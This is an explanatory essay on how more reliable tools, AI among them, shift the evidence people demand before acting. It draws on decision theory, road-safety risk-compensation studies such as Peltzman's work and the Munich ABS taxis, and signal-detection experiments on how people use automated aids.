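# How more reliable AI tools lower the evidence threshold humans demand before acting

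## What an evidence threshold is and how a better tool can move it

An *evidence threshold* is how probable a fact must be, given all the evidence, before a person or institution acts on it. Anyone who acts on uncertain facts sets such a threshold, whether or not they state it. A doctor treats a disease that a scan suggests, a detective arrests the man a witness picked out, a website deletes a post that looks like a threat, and each will sometimes be wrong.

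Tools now supply much of that evidence, and many of them, especially AI systems, keep getting more accurate. Greater accuracy should mean fewer mistakes, but people who use a better tool may also collect less evidence of their own, check the output less, or act more often. Any of these changes can offset part of the gain, and in principle all of it. They can also be correct, because someone who demands as much corroboration for a nearly perfect tool as for a poor one wastes effort and leaves real cases unattended. A drop in the evidence people ask for therefore doesn't by itself show that they rely on the tool too much. Distinguishing justified reliance from excessive reliance requires knowing where a threshold comes from and which part of the calculation the tool has altered.

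### Setting the threshold by the costs of error

A *false alarm* is acting, or raising an alert, when the thing sought is absent. A *miss* is failing to do so when it is present. If the fact in question has probability P, acting costs (1 − P) × C(wrongful action) on average and holding back costs P × C(missed action). Acting becomes the cheaper course once

P > C(wrongful action) / [C(wrongful action) + C(missed action)].

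If acting wrongly is nine times as bad as wrongly failing to act, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to juries in 1968, and *The Uncertainty of Proof* derives an equivalent formula from his article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* uses the 9-to-1 ratio to illustrate a criminal conviction and the equal ratio for a civil suit.

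The threshold depends only on how bad each error is relative to the other. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change the balance, so high stakes don't justify a strict standard unless we also know which error they make worse. Kaplow compares this to medicine, where a sensible doctor deciding on surgery considers both whether the patient is likely to have the disease and how much the operation would help a patient who has it and harm one who doesn't.

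Thresholds can therefore be far below one half. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. In the paper's illustrative figures, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudster gains it $20, approving an honest purchase earns it 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses it the full amount. On a $1,000 purchase, the bank does better on average by refusing once the probability of fraud passes about 4%.

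The same threshold can produce different numbers of each kind of error. Many lawyers have read Blackstone's maxim, that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer, as a demand for 91% certainty. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that this inference fails because a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones and how many defendants are guilty. Likewise, counting any tool's errors does not reveal what threshold its users applied.

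Kaplow uses "evidence threshold" for the strength of evidence required, not for the resulting probability. This usage is closer to what psychologists call a *response criterion*, the strength of evidence above which an observer answers "yes" in the signal detection model used in laboratory research. When a tool changes, the required strength of evidence and the resulting probability may not change together. Kaplow imagines a clinic that replaces its diagnostic meter with a more accurate one built on a different kind of test. The two scales may have no natural correspondence, so a lower cutoff reading on the new meter doesn't necessarily mean that the clinic accepts less certainty.

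### What a more reliable tool changes

Bayes' rule shows how a tool's output should change the probability that a fact is true. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that the fact is true divided by the probability that it is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of real cases the tool flags divided by the share of other cases it flags. Evidence for the fact that does not come from the tool is *independent evidence*. If the likelihood ratio is 9, a positive result raises the probability to 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, only if the independent evidence has already brought the odds to 1 to 1.

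| Real cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Odds multiplied by | Probability needed from independent evidence to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | about 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 | about 0.9% |

The threshold is 0.9 in every row, but the amount that people must find out for themselves falls steeply as the tools improve. A detective with the weakest tool needs a suspect with an even chance of being guilty before running the search. With the middle tool, a one-in-twelve chance is enough.

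These figures assume that the tool performs as well on the cases at hand as it did in testing, which is why *reliability* has to mean how often its output is correct on the cases it is used on. They also show why high reliability alone is no licence to act. Suppose the *base rate*, how common the thing sought is among the cases examined, is 1 in 1,000, and someone runs the 99% tool on 100,000 people. It flags 99 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the 99,900 others. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of its positive results that are correct, is then 9%. (Machine-learning researchers call this share "precision". *Weapon precision* is a different thing: how close a weapon lands to its aim point, whether or not the right target was there.)

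Multiplying the odds in this way also requires the second piece of evidence to be independent of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras trained on the same spot. If the first films a passer-by who merely resembles the defendant, the second will probably film the same passer-by, so a court that gives both recordings full weight counts one fact twice. Similarly, when a person looks at the photograph a face-matching system has selected and agrees that it looks similar, their agreement may not be independent evidence.

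### Less evidence, less certainty, or no checking

A better tool can change behaviour in three ways that look much alike from outside. People may need less independent evidence to be equally sure. They may become willing to act while less sure. Or they may stop gathering and checking evidence, and so no longer know how sure they ought to be.

The table describes people needing less independent evidence, which is justified if the tool is as reliable as they believe. If they overestimate its reliability, they act on facts that are less probable than they think. For example, someone who thinks a positive result multiplies the odds by 99 will act on cases with a prior probability of 8%, believing the result makes them 90% probable. If the true multiplier is 9, they are only about 45% probable. *Automation bias*, which means following automated advice over contrary evidence or missing a problem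 because the system did not flag it, is largely this kind of error. In the first form, the user has independent evidence but gives it too little weight. In the second, the user may not look for it at all.

Some philosophers object to relying almost entirely on one tool, even when everyone judges its reliability correctly. In a standard puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nothing identifies the one who did not take part. Any one of them is guilty with probability 0.99, yet most people are reluctant to convict a prisoner picked at random. Some American appellate courts have upheld convictions on a DNA database match with no other evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement over whether such a match resembles the prison yard case. Cost-based thresholds still have defenders. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*,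 argues that judges should minimise expected "justice costs". Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, discusses the proposal to set thresholds the same way for sanctions against people who have not yet offended. The puzzle does not change the arithmetic, but it does raise the practical worry that when one tool supplies almost all the evidence, a flaw in it affects every decision and nothing else in the file exposes it.

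When people become willing to act while less sure, the threshold itself has moved. According to the cost formula, it should move only if the costs do. For example, if a new procedure makes wrongful actions easier to reverse, so that their cost drops from 9 to 4 while a miss still costs 1, the threshold should fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Rarer errors are not a reason to lower it, because the probability already reflects them, and lowering the threshold as well would count the tool's reliability twice.

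Kaplow adds a complication for law, where people change their behavior in response to the courts. More accurate courts deter more wrongdoing, which makes further deterrence less valuable and favors a higher evidence threshold. But they also discourage fewer innocent people from useful activities, which favors a lower one. Kaplow concludes that little can be said in general about whether greater accuracy should raise or lower the optimal threshold. This is a reason to distrust any simple rule that better tools warrant lower standards, or that they never do.

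A related effect is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a protective measure makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely, though how much drivers actually do this is disputed. This is a reasonable trade if the brakes are as good as they feel and the driver bears the consequences, but a pedestrian who could be hit may not find it reasonable. The formula has to include the harm a wrongful action does to everyone, because the people who set thresholds often feel only the harm to themselves.

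It can also be rational to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. The value of verifying is roughly the AI's error rate, times the chance that the check catches an error, times the value of a correction, minus the effort of checking. Suppose a correction is worth 100 to the worker, and a check catches half the errors and takes effort equivalent to 1. At a 10% error rate, each check gains an average of 5 before subtracting the effort. At 1%, it gains only 0.5, which is less than the effort, so the worker should stop.

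If the employer loses 300 from each uncorrected error, though, the same check is still worth 1.5 to the employer. Huang and colleagues show that this gap alone, without any bias or misjudgement, can make an employer worse off after workers get AI. Among workers who are poor at spotting errors, a more capable AI can widen the problem because more of them delegate without verifying. A slight improvement in the AI can also move a worker abruptly from doing the whole task to delegating all of it. Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician reading scans. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 15 and spent about a third less time per case. A difference of two cases is no evidence of harm, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise only as an illustration.

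Employers cannot easily pay people to start checking again. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting any effort from people grows without limit as the AI improves. When the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, diligent and idle reviewers hand in almost identical work. Effort then makes a difference only a tenth as often as when the AI was wrong one time in ten, so the bonus for correct answers has to be about ten times as large. The result builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who called the problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

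*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so calling someone complacent implies a judgement about how much checking would have been right. A pilot who checks a dependable instrument less often than a faulty one is not complacent in this sense. But someone who has stopped checking altogether cannot notice when the tool becomes less reliable, for instance because it is being used on a new kind of case. This is a reason to keep checking a sample of cases even when checking every one is no longer worthwhile.

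### The arithmetic of the offset

Suppose an agency acts 1,000 times a year and is wrong 10% of the time, which makes 100 wrongful actions. A better tool halves the error rate, so the same 1,000 actions would include 50 wrongful ones. But the agency trusts the tool and now acts 4,000 times, which at a 5% error rate makes 200 wrongful actions. The *offset* is the share of a tool's expected safety gain that is lost because people change their behaviour. Here wrongful actions were expected to fall by 50 but rose by 100, a difference of 150, so the offset is 300%. If the agency acted 2,000 times, the offset would be 100% and the whole gain would be lost. Wrongful actions fall only if the number of actions grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks.

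The agency's correct actions also rose, from 900 to 3,800, so it avoided 2,900 more misses. At the 9-to-1 ratio, the extra 100 wrongful actions add 900 units of harm and the avoided misses prevent 2,900. Total harm has fallen, although twice as many people have been wronged. It would have risen only if a wrongful action were more than 29 times as bad as a miss. The same policy can look like a failure or a success depending on whether a report gives only the 200 errors or only the halved error rate.

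An average error rate can also hide actions that should never have been taken. The 4,000 might consist of 3,500 strong cases with 50 errors and 500 weak ones with 150. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the weak cases are wrong 30% of the time, and at the 9-to-1 ratio they do more harm than good. The threshold applies to each action, but an agency that lowers it for the last few hundred cases will see little change in its overall accuracy.

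Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, formally model the growth in volume. A worker with limited hours sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, then reviews and repairs the output. Spending longer on each review leaves time for fewer projects. As the AI improves, the worker rightly reviews less and takes on more projects, and if the worker judges the AI correctly, the number of successful projects never falls. If the worker overrates the AI by enough, that number can fall, even below what the worker would have achieved without AI. Underrating the AI also reduces output, but in that case improving the AI never lowers it.

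In an example using Qi and Wang's equations, a worker has 100 hours, each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of repair fixes a failed output 63% of the time. Without AI, the worker does best by taking on about 47 projects, of which 32 succeed. With an AI that succeeds alone 29% of the time, a worker who knows that rate takes on 62 projects and completes 38. A worker who believes the AI succeeds half the time stops reviewing its output, takes on 100 projects, and completes 29.

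In the same example, failures rise from 15 without AI to 24 when the worker judges the AI's reliability accurately and 71 when the worker overrates it. The model scores a failed project as zero, which assumes that failure wastes time but does no other harm. If a failure is a wrongful arrest or a bomb on the wrong house, the rise from 15 to 24 also matters, and it occurs even though the worker's beliefs about the AI are accurate.

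Judging a real tool therefore takes four pieces of information. The first is how reliable it was on the cases where people used it, which the maker's test results do not establish if those cases differ from the test cases. The second is how much evidence people required before and after they got the tool, or before and after it improved. The third is who bore the errors, since those people may have had no say in the threshold. The fourth is how total harm changed, counting both wrongful actions and misses.

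## Seat belts, anti-lock brakes and driver assistance

Since the 1970s, economists and traffic researchers have tried to measure how much riskier driving offsets the benefits of safety equipment. Drivers apply a threshold for how probable a safe outcome must seem before they pull out, overtake or follow another car. When they compensate for better equipment by taking shorter gaps, driving faster or paying less attention, they "use up" some of the added safety, as Hedlund put it in a lecture to injury-prevention researchers.

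### Peltzman's claim of a full offset

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required cars to have a set of safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be about 20% higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman thought these studies had ignored changes in how people drove. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) and a journal article of the same year, he argued that drivers had responded to the devices by taking more risks.

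Peltzman's model treats safety as something drivers can trade for other things they want, such as a quicker journey. *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) traces the model back to work by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970. In the model, a padded dashboard reduces the harm a driver can expect from a crash, so drivers drive fast more often. This causes extra crashes, and the padding does not protect the pedestrians who are hit.

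Suppose 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die in a year, and new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in any given crash by 20%. If nobody drives differently, deaths fall from 100 to 84. If drivers have 19% more crashes of every kind, about 76 occupants and 24 pedestrians die, and the total returns to about 100.

To test the model, Peltzman fitted an equation to US death rates from 1947 to 1965, using variables such as income and alcohol consumption, and projected it forward to 1972 to estimate what would have happened without regulation. Actual deaths were close to the projection. Peltzman's most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). The figures over time also pointed to fewer deaths among occupants and more among pedestrians, though a comparison between states did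 not. Peltzman attributed the lack of an overall effect partly to changed driving and partly to buyers who would have chosen some of the safety equipment without a law.

A projection of this kind attributes to regulation whatever else changed on the roads after 1965, so its accuracy depends on the equation behind it. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted the result with several studies that had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths. Robertson reanalyzed Peltzman's data and found numerous errors, and the model failed to predict death rates even for years before the regulations.

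A more direct test is to compare cars built to the standards with cars that were not. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) did this using data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, controlling for vehicle type and age. The standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile, and about 37,000 fewer deaths in all. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's model predicts more. Later research in many settings has found that people do respond to safety measures by taking more risks, but that this generally offsets less than half of the direct benefit.

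### Partial compensation or a fixed target

Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, proposed a simple measure of these responses in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety.

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody altered their behaviour. The feedback from road users is f, and the offset is −f. If f is 0, the prediction holds. If f is −1, the whole gain disappears, and below −1 the measure makes the road more dangerous.

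Evans and a colleague, Robert Herman, directly measured something close to a driver's threshold. On private roads, they asked people in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car, with their own car's acceleration set to either normal or restricted. With normal acceleration, drivers could have accepted a gap 0.50 seconds shorter and been as safe as with restricted acceleration. They accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the extra safety margin and left them slightly safer.

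Seat belts produce almost none of this. From the deaths that followed belt laws, Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers lose at most a tenth of the benefit and may even become more careful. When police in Newfoundland began enforcing a belt law, use rose from 16% to 77%. Drivers' speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions changed about as much as they did in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. However, in a Dutch experiment described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, habitual non-users who were asked to buckle up on real roads drove faster, followed more closely and braked later. Habitual non-users are an unusual group, though, so their reaction is weak evidence about the average driver.

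In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a much stronger theory, *risk homeostasis*. He argued that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of risky and safe behaviour, settle on an acceptable level of risk, and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. The geographer John Adams called this mechanism a "risk thermostat". Better insulation doesn't keep a room with a thermostat warmer for long, because the thermostat turns the heating down. Safer cars would likewise leave accident rates unchanged unless the level of risk people accept also changed. Wilde therefore favoured policies aimed at changing that level, such as rewards for driving without accidents.

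Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 is one of the theory's best examples. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to normal within about six weeks. Deaths also fell, but took around two years to return to normal. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with Robertson and Pless, Wilde argues that drivers took extra care until they learned that the new arrangement was less dangerous than it felt. The case is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but they could do so without having a fixed target level of risk.

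Most researchers reject the idea of a target level of risk because accident rates vary too much. Evans notes that deaths per mile on some US rural roads were more than nine times those on urban interstates, and that the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times the rate in 1988. Adjusting for different speeds still leaves large gaps. A defender of Wilde can answer that drivers hold *perceived* risk constant, and perhaps someone on a modern motorway does feel about as safe as someone on a country road in 1920. But the theory would then be about how safe drivers feel, and would no longer predict that safety equipment won't reduce accidents.

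### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, which keeps the car steerable and usually shortens the stopping distance. One forecast based on German crash records was that fitting ABS to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested ABS in a Munich taxi fleet whose cabs were identical except that some had ABS and others had conventional brakes. They assigned drivers to cabs at random, so riskier drivers could not choose one kind over the other. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a paper on the project, presents it as a direct test of risk homeostasis, using accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observations of driving from 1985 and 1986.

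The two groups had about the same accident rate. Wilde's book *Target Risk* reports 747 accidents in total over three years, with a slightly but not significantly higher rate for the ABS cabs. The researchers also hid accelerometers in ten cabs of each kind and recorded more hard braking in those with ABS. Observers who didn't know which brakes a cab had then rode as passengers on 113 trips, and rated the ABS drivers as turning more sharply and keeping to their lanes less accurately.

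Whether drivers offset all of the brakes' benefit depends on how severe the crashes were. ABS cabs had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. Evans thinks the extra crashes were milder than those the brakes prevented, which would mean that total harm fell, though by less than the engineers expected. Wilde reports no difference in severity and so counts the whole benefit as lost. There were too few accidents to settle this. Even if the two groups had equal shares of the 747 accidents, chance alone could move the comparison by about 14% in either direction, so a real reduction of 10% could have gone undetected.

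The driving observations are stronger evidence, and they suggest two kinds of response. Some of the change may have come from drivers making a fair trade of safety for speed, since they earn more when they complete more trips. But the researchers also found that drivers overestimated what the brakes could do in certain conditions, and Evans describes drivers relaxing more on snow and ice than the brakes justified. These drivers were acting on a mistaken belief about the tool's reliability.

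Results from ordinary cars were mixed too. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), compared seven General Motors models that lacked ABS in 1991 and had it as standard in 1992. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Their risk of rolling over, relative to other crashes, was 39% higher. Drivers may have been going faster, but some of the extra rear impacts would happen without any change in behaviour, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. Crash totals alone cannot separate that mechanical effect from compensation by drivers.

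### Emergency braking and partial automation

Newer systems monitor the road and brake or steer automatically. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, has reduced crashes on ordinary roads. In March 2026 the Highway Loss Data Institute, a US insurance research body, published a comparison of bundles of safety features on Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that cars with front AEB alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people. With the fullest bundle, which added pedestrian detection, automatic braking in reverse and lane-keeping features, property claims were 39% lower and injury claims 21% lower, though the injury figure was not statistically significant. An alert for tired or distracted drivers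 added no measurable benefit.

These percentages already include any change in how people drove, because they come from claims by ordinary drivers. The offset can't be calculated from them, since nobody knows how large the reduction would have been if behaviour had stayed the same. The newest bundles also had improved versions of the older features, and much of the gain from reverse braking came from fewer bumps in parking lots. Still, both types of claim fell, and both measure harm to people outside the insured car, where Peltzman expected the losses to appear. National figures are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) cites preliminary data showing US pedestrian deaths down nearly 11% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, with no cause established.

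Partial automation has a much weaker record. These systems keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver is supposed to keep watching. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) found no clear benefit beyond what features such as AEB already provided. Its researcher Jessica Cicchino analysed police-reported crashes in 17 states, and the figures for one car, the Nissan Rogue, seemed at first to show a benefit. Compared with Rogues without crash avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower with AEB and forward collision warning, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with full partial automation.

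But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system, and it was largest in the dark. Cicchino found that the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. BMWs with partial automation showed no significant reduction in the lane-departure crashes that the system might have prevented.

One possible reason for the missing benefit is that drivers stop paying attention. IIHS warns that the technology can create a false sense of security and bore people into tuning out, as happens in other work where people monitor automation. Another is that AEB already prevents many of the same crashes, which leaves little for partial automation to add. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using the crash records, partly because the records don't show whether the system was on. Some evidence is favourable. LeBlanc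 and colleagues (2023) found less hard braking among Cadillac drivers with General Motors' Super Cruise engaged than when they drove manually in similar conditions.

The design of a driver assistance system also affects how much attention drivers pay. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an IIHS study in which drivers were more likely to stay engaged if they could make small steering corrections without switching the system off.

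### When people compensate, and at whose expense

People compensate most when they notice the protection, gain something from the riskier behaviour and have a way to adjust. Drivers feel better brakes every time they use them, and can use them to shorten a trip. Evans knew of no case in which a safety change that road users couldn't notice, such as a reinforced door, had measurably changed their behaviour. Seat belts are visible, but they reduce the harm from a crash rather than the chance of having one, so drivers still have reason to avoid crashes. A 1997 study of Oslo taxis, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, fits this pattern. Taxis with ABS followed the car ahead more closely, while airbags made no such difference.

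The ability to adjust also matters in the laboratory. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes et al. gave people in a simulator enough control over their driving to cancel out a change in risk, and the drivers overcompensated on some behaviours. They may have been bolder because a simulated crash could not hurt them.

People can also respond to a safety measure that barely protects them. Evans describes a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones, in which cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but even allowing for that, pedestrians there were about twice as likely to be hit. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. Similarly, anyone who trusts a tool because its output looks authoritative feels safer without being better protected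 from its errors.

Many AI tools meet all three conditions. Their users see the output, save time by checking less of it, and can decide how much to check. But these users often lack the restraint that drivers have. Drivers who follow too closely risk being hurt themselves, but when a detective trusts a weak face match, it is the person wrongly identified who may go to jail. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for allocating extra medical care that used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs, and they were the ones harmed by the error. Drivers also learn within days how their brakes behave, whereas someone who wrongly rejects a job applicant or a benefit claim may never find out. The offsets could therefore be larger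 than the modest ones found on the road when a tool's mistakes harm people other than its user.

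## Laboratory experiments on alarms and chatbot answers

Crash records rarely show how sure a driver was before pulling out. In a laboratory, researchers can choose how often a tool errs, know the right answer on every trial, and calculate how much the tool's output should have changed a person's mind. In these experiments, people who use a simple alarm of known reliability tend to trust it less than they should, while people who consult a chatbot often accept wrong answers.

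### How far an alarm should move the criterion

Signal detection theory dates from the 1940s and models choices between two possibilities, such as whether or not a bag contains a weapon (the "signal"). Each bag gives the observer an impression of how likely a weapon is, but some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. In the usual version of the model, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for bags with weapons and one for bags without. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. An observer with a d' of 0 is guessing, and one with a d' of 1.5 who favours neither answer is right 77% of the time.

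The observer answers "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than the response criterion, c. A criterion of 0 lies halfway between the two curves, and a negative one means weaker evidence is enough for a "yes". Lowering the criterion turns some misses into correct detections but causes more false alarms. It doesn't make the observer better at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

In 1985, D. E. Robinson and R. D. Sorkin extended the theory to people who work with an automated aid. In their *contingent criterion model*, the aid first outputs "yes" or "no". The person then examines the evidence, applying a lower criterion after a "yes" and a higher one after a "no".

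How much lower depends on the aid's positive predictive value (PPV). If both kinds of error are equally bad, the person should answer "yes" once a signal is more likely than not. After a "yes" from the aid, the odds of a signal start at PPV / (1 − PPV), and an impression of strength x multiplies them by e^(d'x). The odds are even when x equals

c = ln[(1 − PPV) / PPV] / d',

which is the ideal criterion in *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement that the American Psychological Association published online. The more reliable the aid, the lower this criterion, although the evidence threshold stays at 50%. If one error is worse than the other, both criteria move by the same amount, and the distance between them does not change.

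Suppose that someone with a d' of 1.5 uses an aid that is equally good at recognising signals and their absence, and that half the cases are signals. The formulas in the supplement then give these results:

| Aid | Criterion after a "yes" | Share of the aid's false alarms that the user accepts | User's total false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (no aid) | – | 23% |
| 70% reliable | −0.56 | 43% | 19% |
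| 95% reliable | −1.96 | 89% | 5% |
| 70% reliable, but the user believes 95% | −1.96 | 89% | 27% |

An ideal user accepts twice as large a share of the better aid's false alarms as of the weaker aid's. But the better aid raises false alarms on only 5% of the cases without a signal, compared with 30% for the weaker one, so the user's own false alarm rate falls from 19% to 5%. Misses fall by the same amount because the example is symmetrical. A study that counts only how often people accept a tool's mistakes can therefore make justified reliance look excessive.

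The last row shows the same shift in a user who believes a 70%-reliable aid is 95% reliable. This user makes more errors than someone with no aid. The belief has to be quite far off for this to happen. In this example, the aid still helps a little until the user believes it is about 88% reliable.

Underestimating an aid also leads to avoidable errors. If the user treats the 95%-reliable aid as 70% reliable, the false alarm rate is 11%, which is half the unaided rate but more than twice what it would be if the user judged the aid correctly. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found the same pattern across many combinations of human and machine ability. A person working with an aid can do worse than the person alone if they trust a weak aid too much, and worse than the aid alone if they trust a strong one too little. Misplaced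 trust does little harm when the person and the aid are about equally good.

A strong aid also leaves the person with little to contribute. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with a d' of 1 and an aid with a d' of 2 can reach a combined d' of at most 2.06. In the example above, even an ideal user would reduce the 95%-reliable aid's error rate only from 5% to about 4.7%.

The base rate changes where the criterion starts. If only 1 bag in 100 contains a weapon, an alarm from the 95%-reliable aid is right just 16% of the time. The ideal criterion falls from 3.1 without the aid to 1.1 after an alarm, the same drop as when half the bags contained weapons. But the user should still let the bag through unless it looks clearly suspicious.

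### How people actually use a reliable alarm

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with this ideal in three experiments with 113 participants. The participants looked at square images made of blue and orange dots, split roughly 52 to 48, and decided which colour was more common. On some blocks of trials, an aid displayed its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and showed them after every answer whether they had been correct.

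With orange as the signal, participants detected about 82% of signals without the aid and 90% with it, and the aid lowered their false alarm rate from about 14% to between 8% and 10%. But the aid alone detected 93% of signals with a false alarm rate of 7%, so most participants would have done better by copying it every time. They could have reduced misses and false alarms to about 5% each by using the ideal criteria.

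Participants shifted their criteria in the direction the model predicts, but only about half as far as they should have. Their average criterion was −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid and 0.60 after a "no", when the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. The shifts they made would have been right for an aid that was about 77% reliable. Participants had the aid's true reliability figure and immediate feedback, but still demanded more evidence of their own than the aid's record warranted.

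Two remedies made no clear difference. In the first and third experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, which participants could have used to decide when to overrule it. They seem to have ignored the number, since they did no better than participants who saw only the colour. In the third experiment, participants also gained 5 points for each correct answer and lost 5 for each error, but this did not reliably improve their performance.

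People fall further short of the best possible use of an aid as the aid becomes more reliable. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not. But people using the 60% aid came closest to what an ideal user of the same aid could have achieved, because it deserved almost no weight and they gave it almost none. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 127 participants. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was most difficult, which is when people most needed the help.

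In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants searched more realistic images of bags with a 93%-reliable aid and fell even further short of the ideal than people had in the abstract tasks. They performed about as well as if they had settled each disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin.

These experiments are the best evidence that people do not generally over-rely on machines. A more reliable alarm lowers the amount of independent evidence people demand before acting, but by less than it should. People lose part of the tool's potential benefit, mostly because they overrule it when it is right. Some studies of radiologists who use AI have found similar underuse.

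Overconfidence may be one cause. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort intact products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Each student had an aid, whose positive results were right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the rest. The researchers adjusted the task so that the students' own ability would fall between that of the two aids. Students with the better aid trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves, although it was significantly more accurate than they were, and they used it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of it and improved their results.

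Students with the worse aid also followed it to some extent, and feedback didn't stop them. Wiczorek and Meyer regard this as misuse. But under the contingent criterion model, even a poor aid justifies a small shift in the threshold, because it supplies some information the person lacks. Meyer and Kuchar's approximation implies that an ideal user could have raised d' from about 1.7 to 1.8 with that aid. Some reliance on it was therefore justified, though following it too often would have been a mistake.

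It's also unclear how people arrive at these modest shifts. Bartlett and McCarley's data from 2017 fit two accounts about equally well. In one, a participant lowers the criterion after every "yes" from the aid but not by enough, as people in many detection experiments adjust too little to base rates and payoffs. In the other, a participant adopts the aid's answer on some trials and ignores it on the rest. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first account, partly because the second fit only if participants' rates of deference were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

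Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the two accounts further by having people classify numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model mixed the two, with people switching at random between adjusting their criterion and deferring outright to the automation.

This mixture makes the averages less reassuring. When people only adjust their criterion, they still overrule a false alarm if their own evidence against it is strong, but when they defer outright, they accept even an obvious false alarm. An average that looks cautious may therefore combine cases where people neglected the aid with cases where they accepted it blindly, and the blind acceptance could cause the worst accidents.

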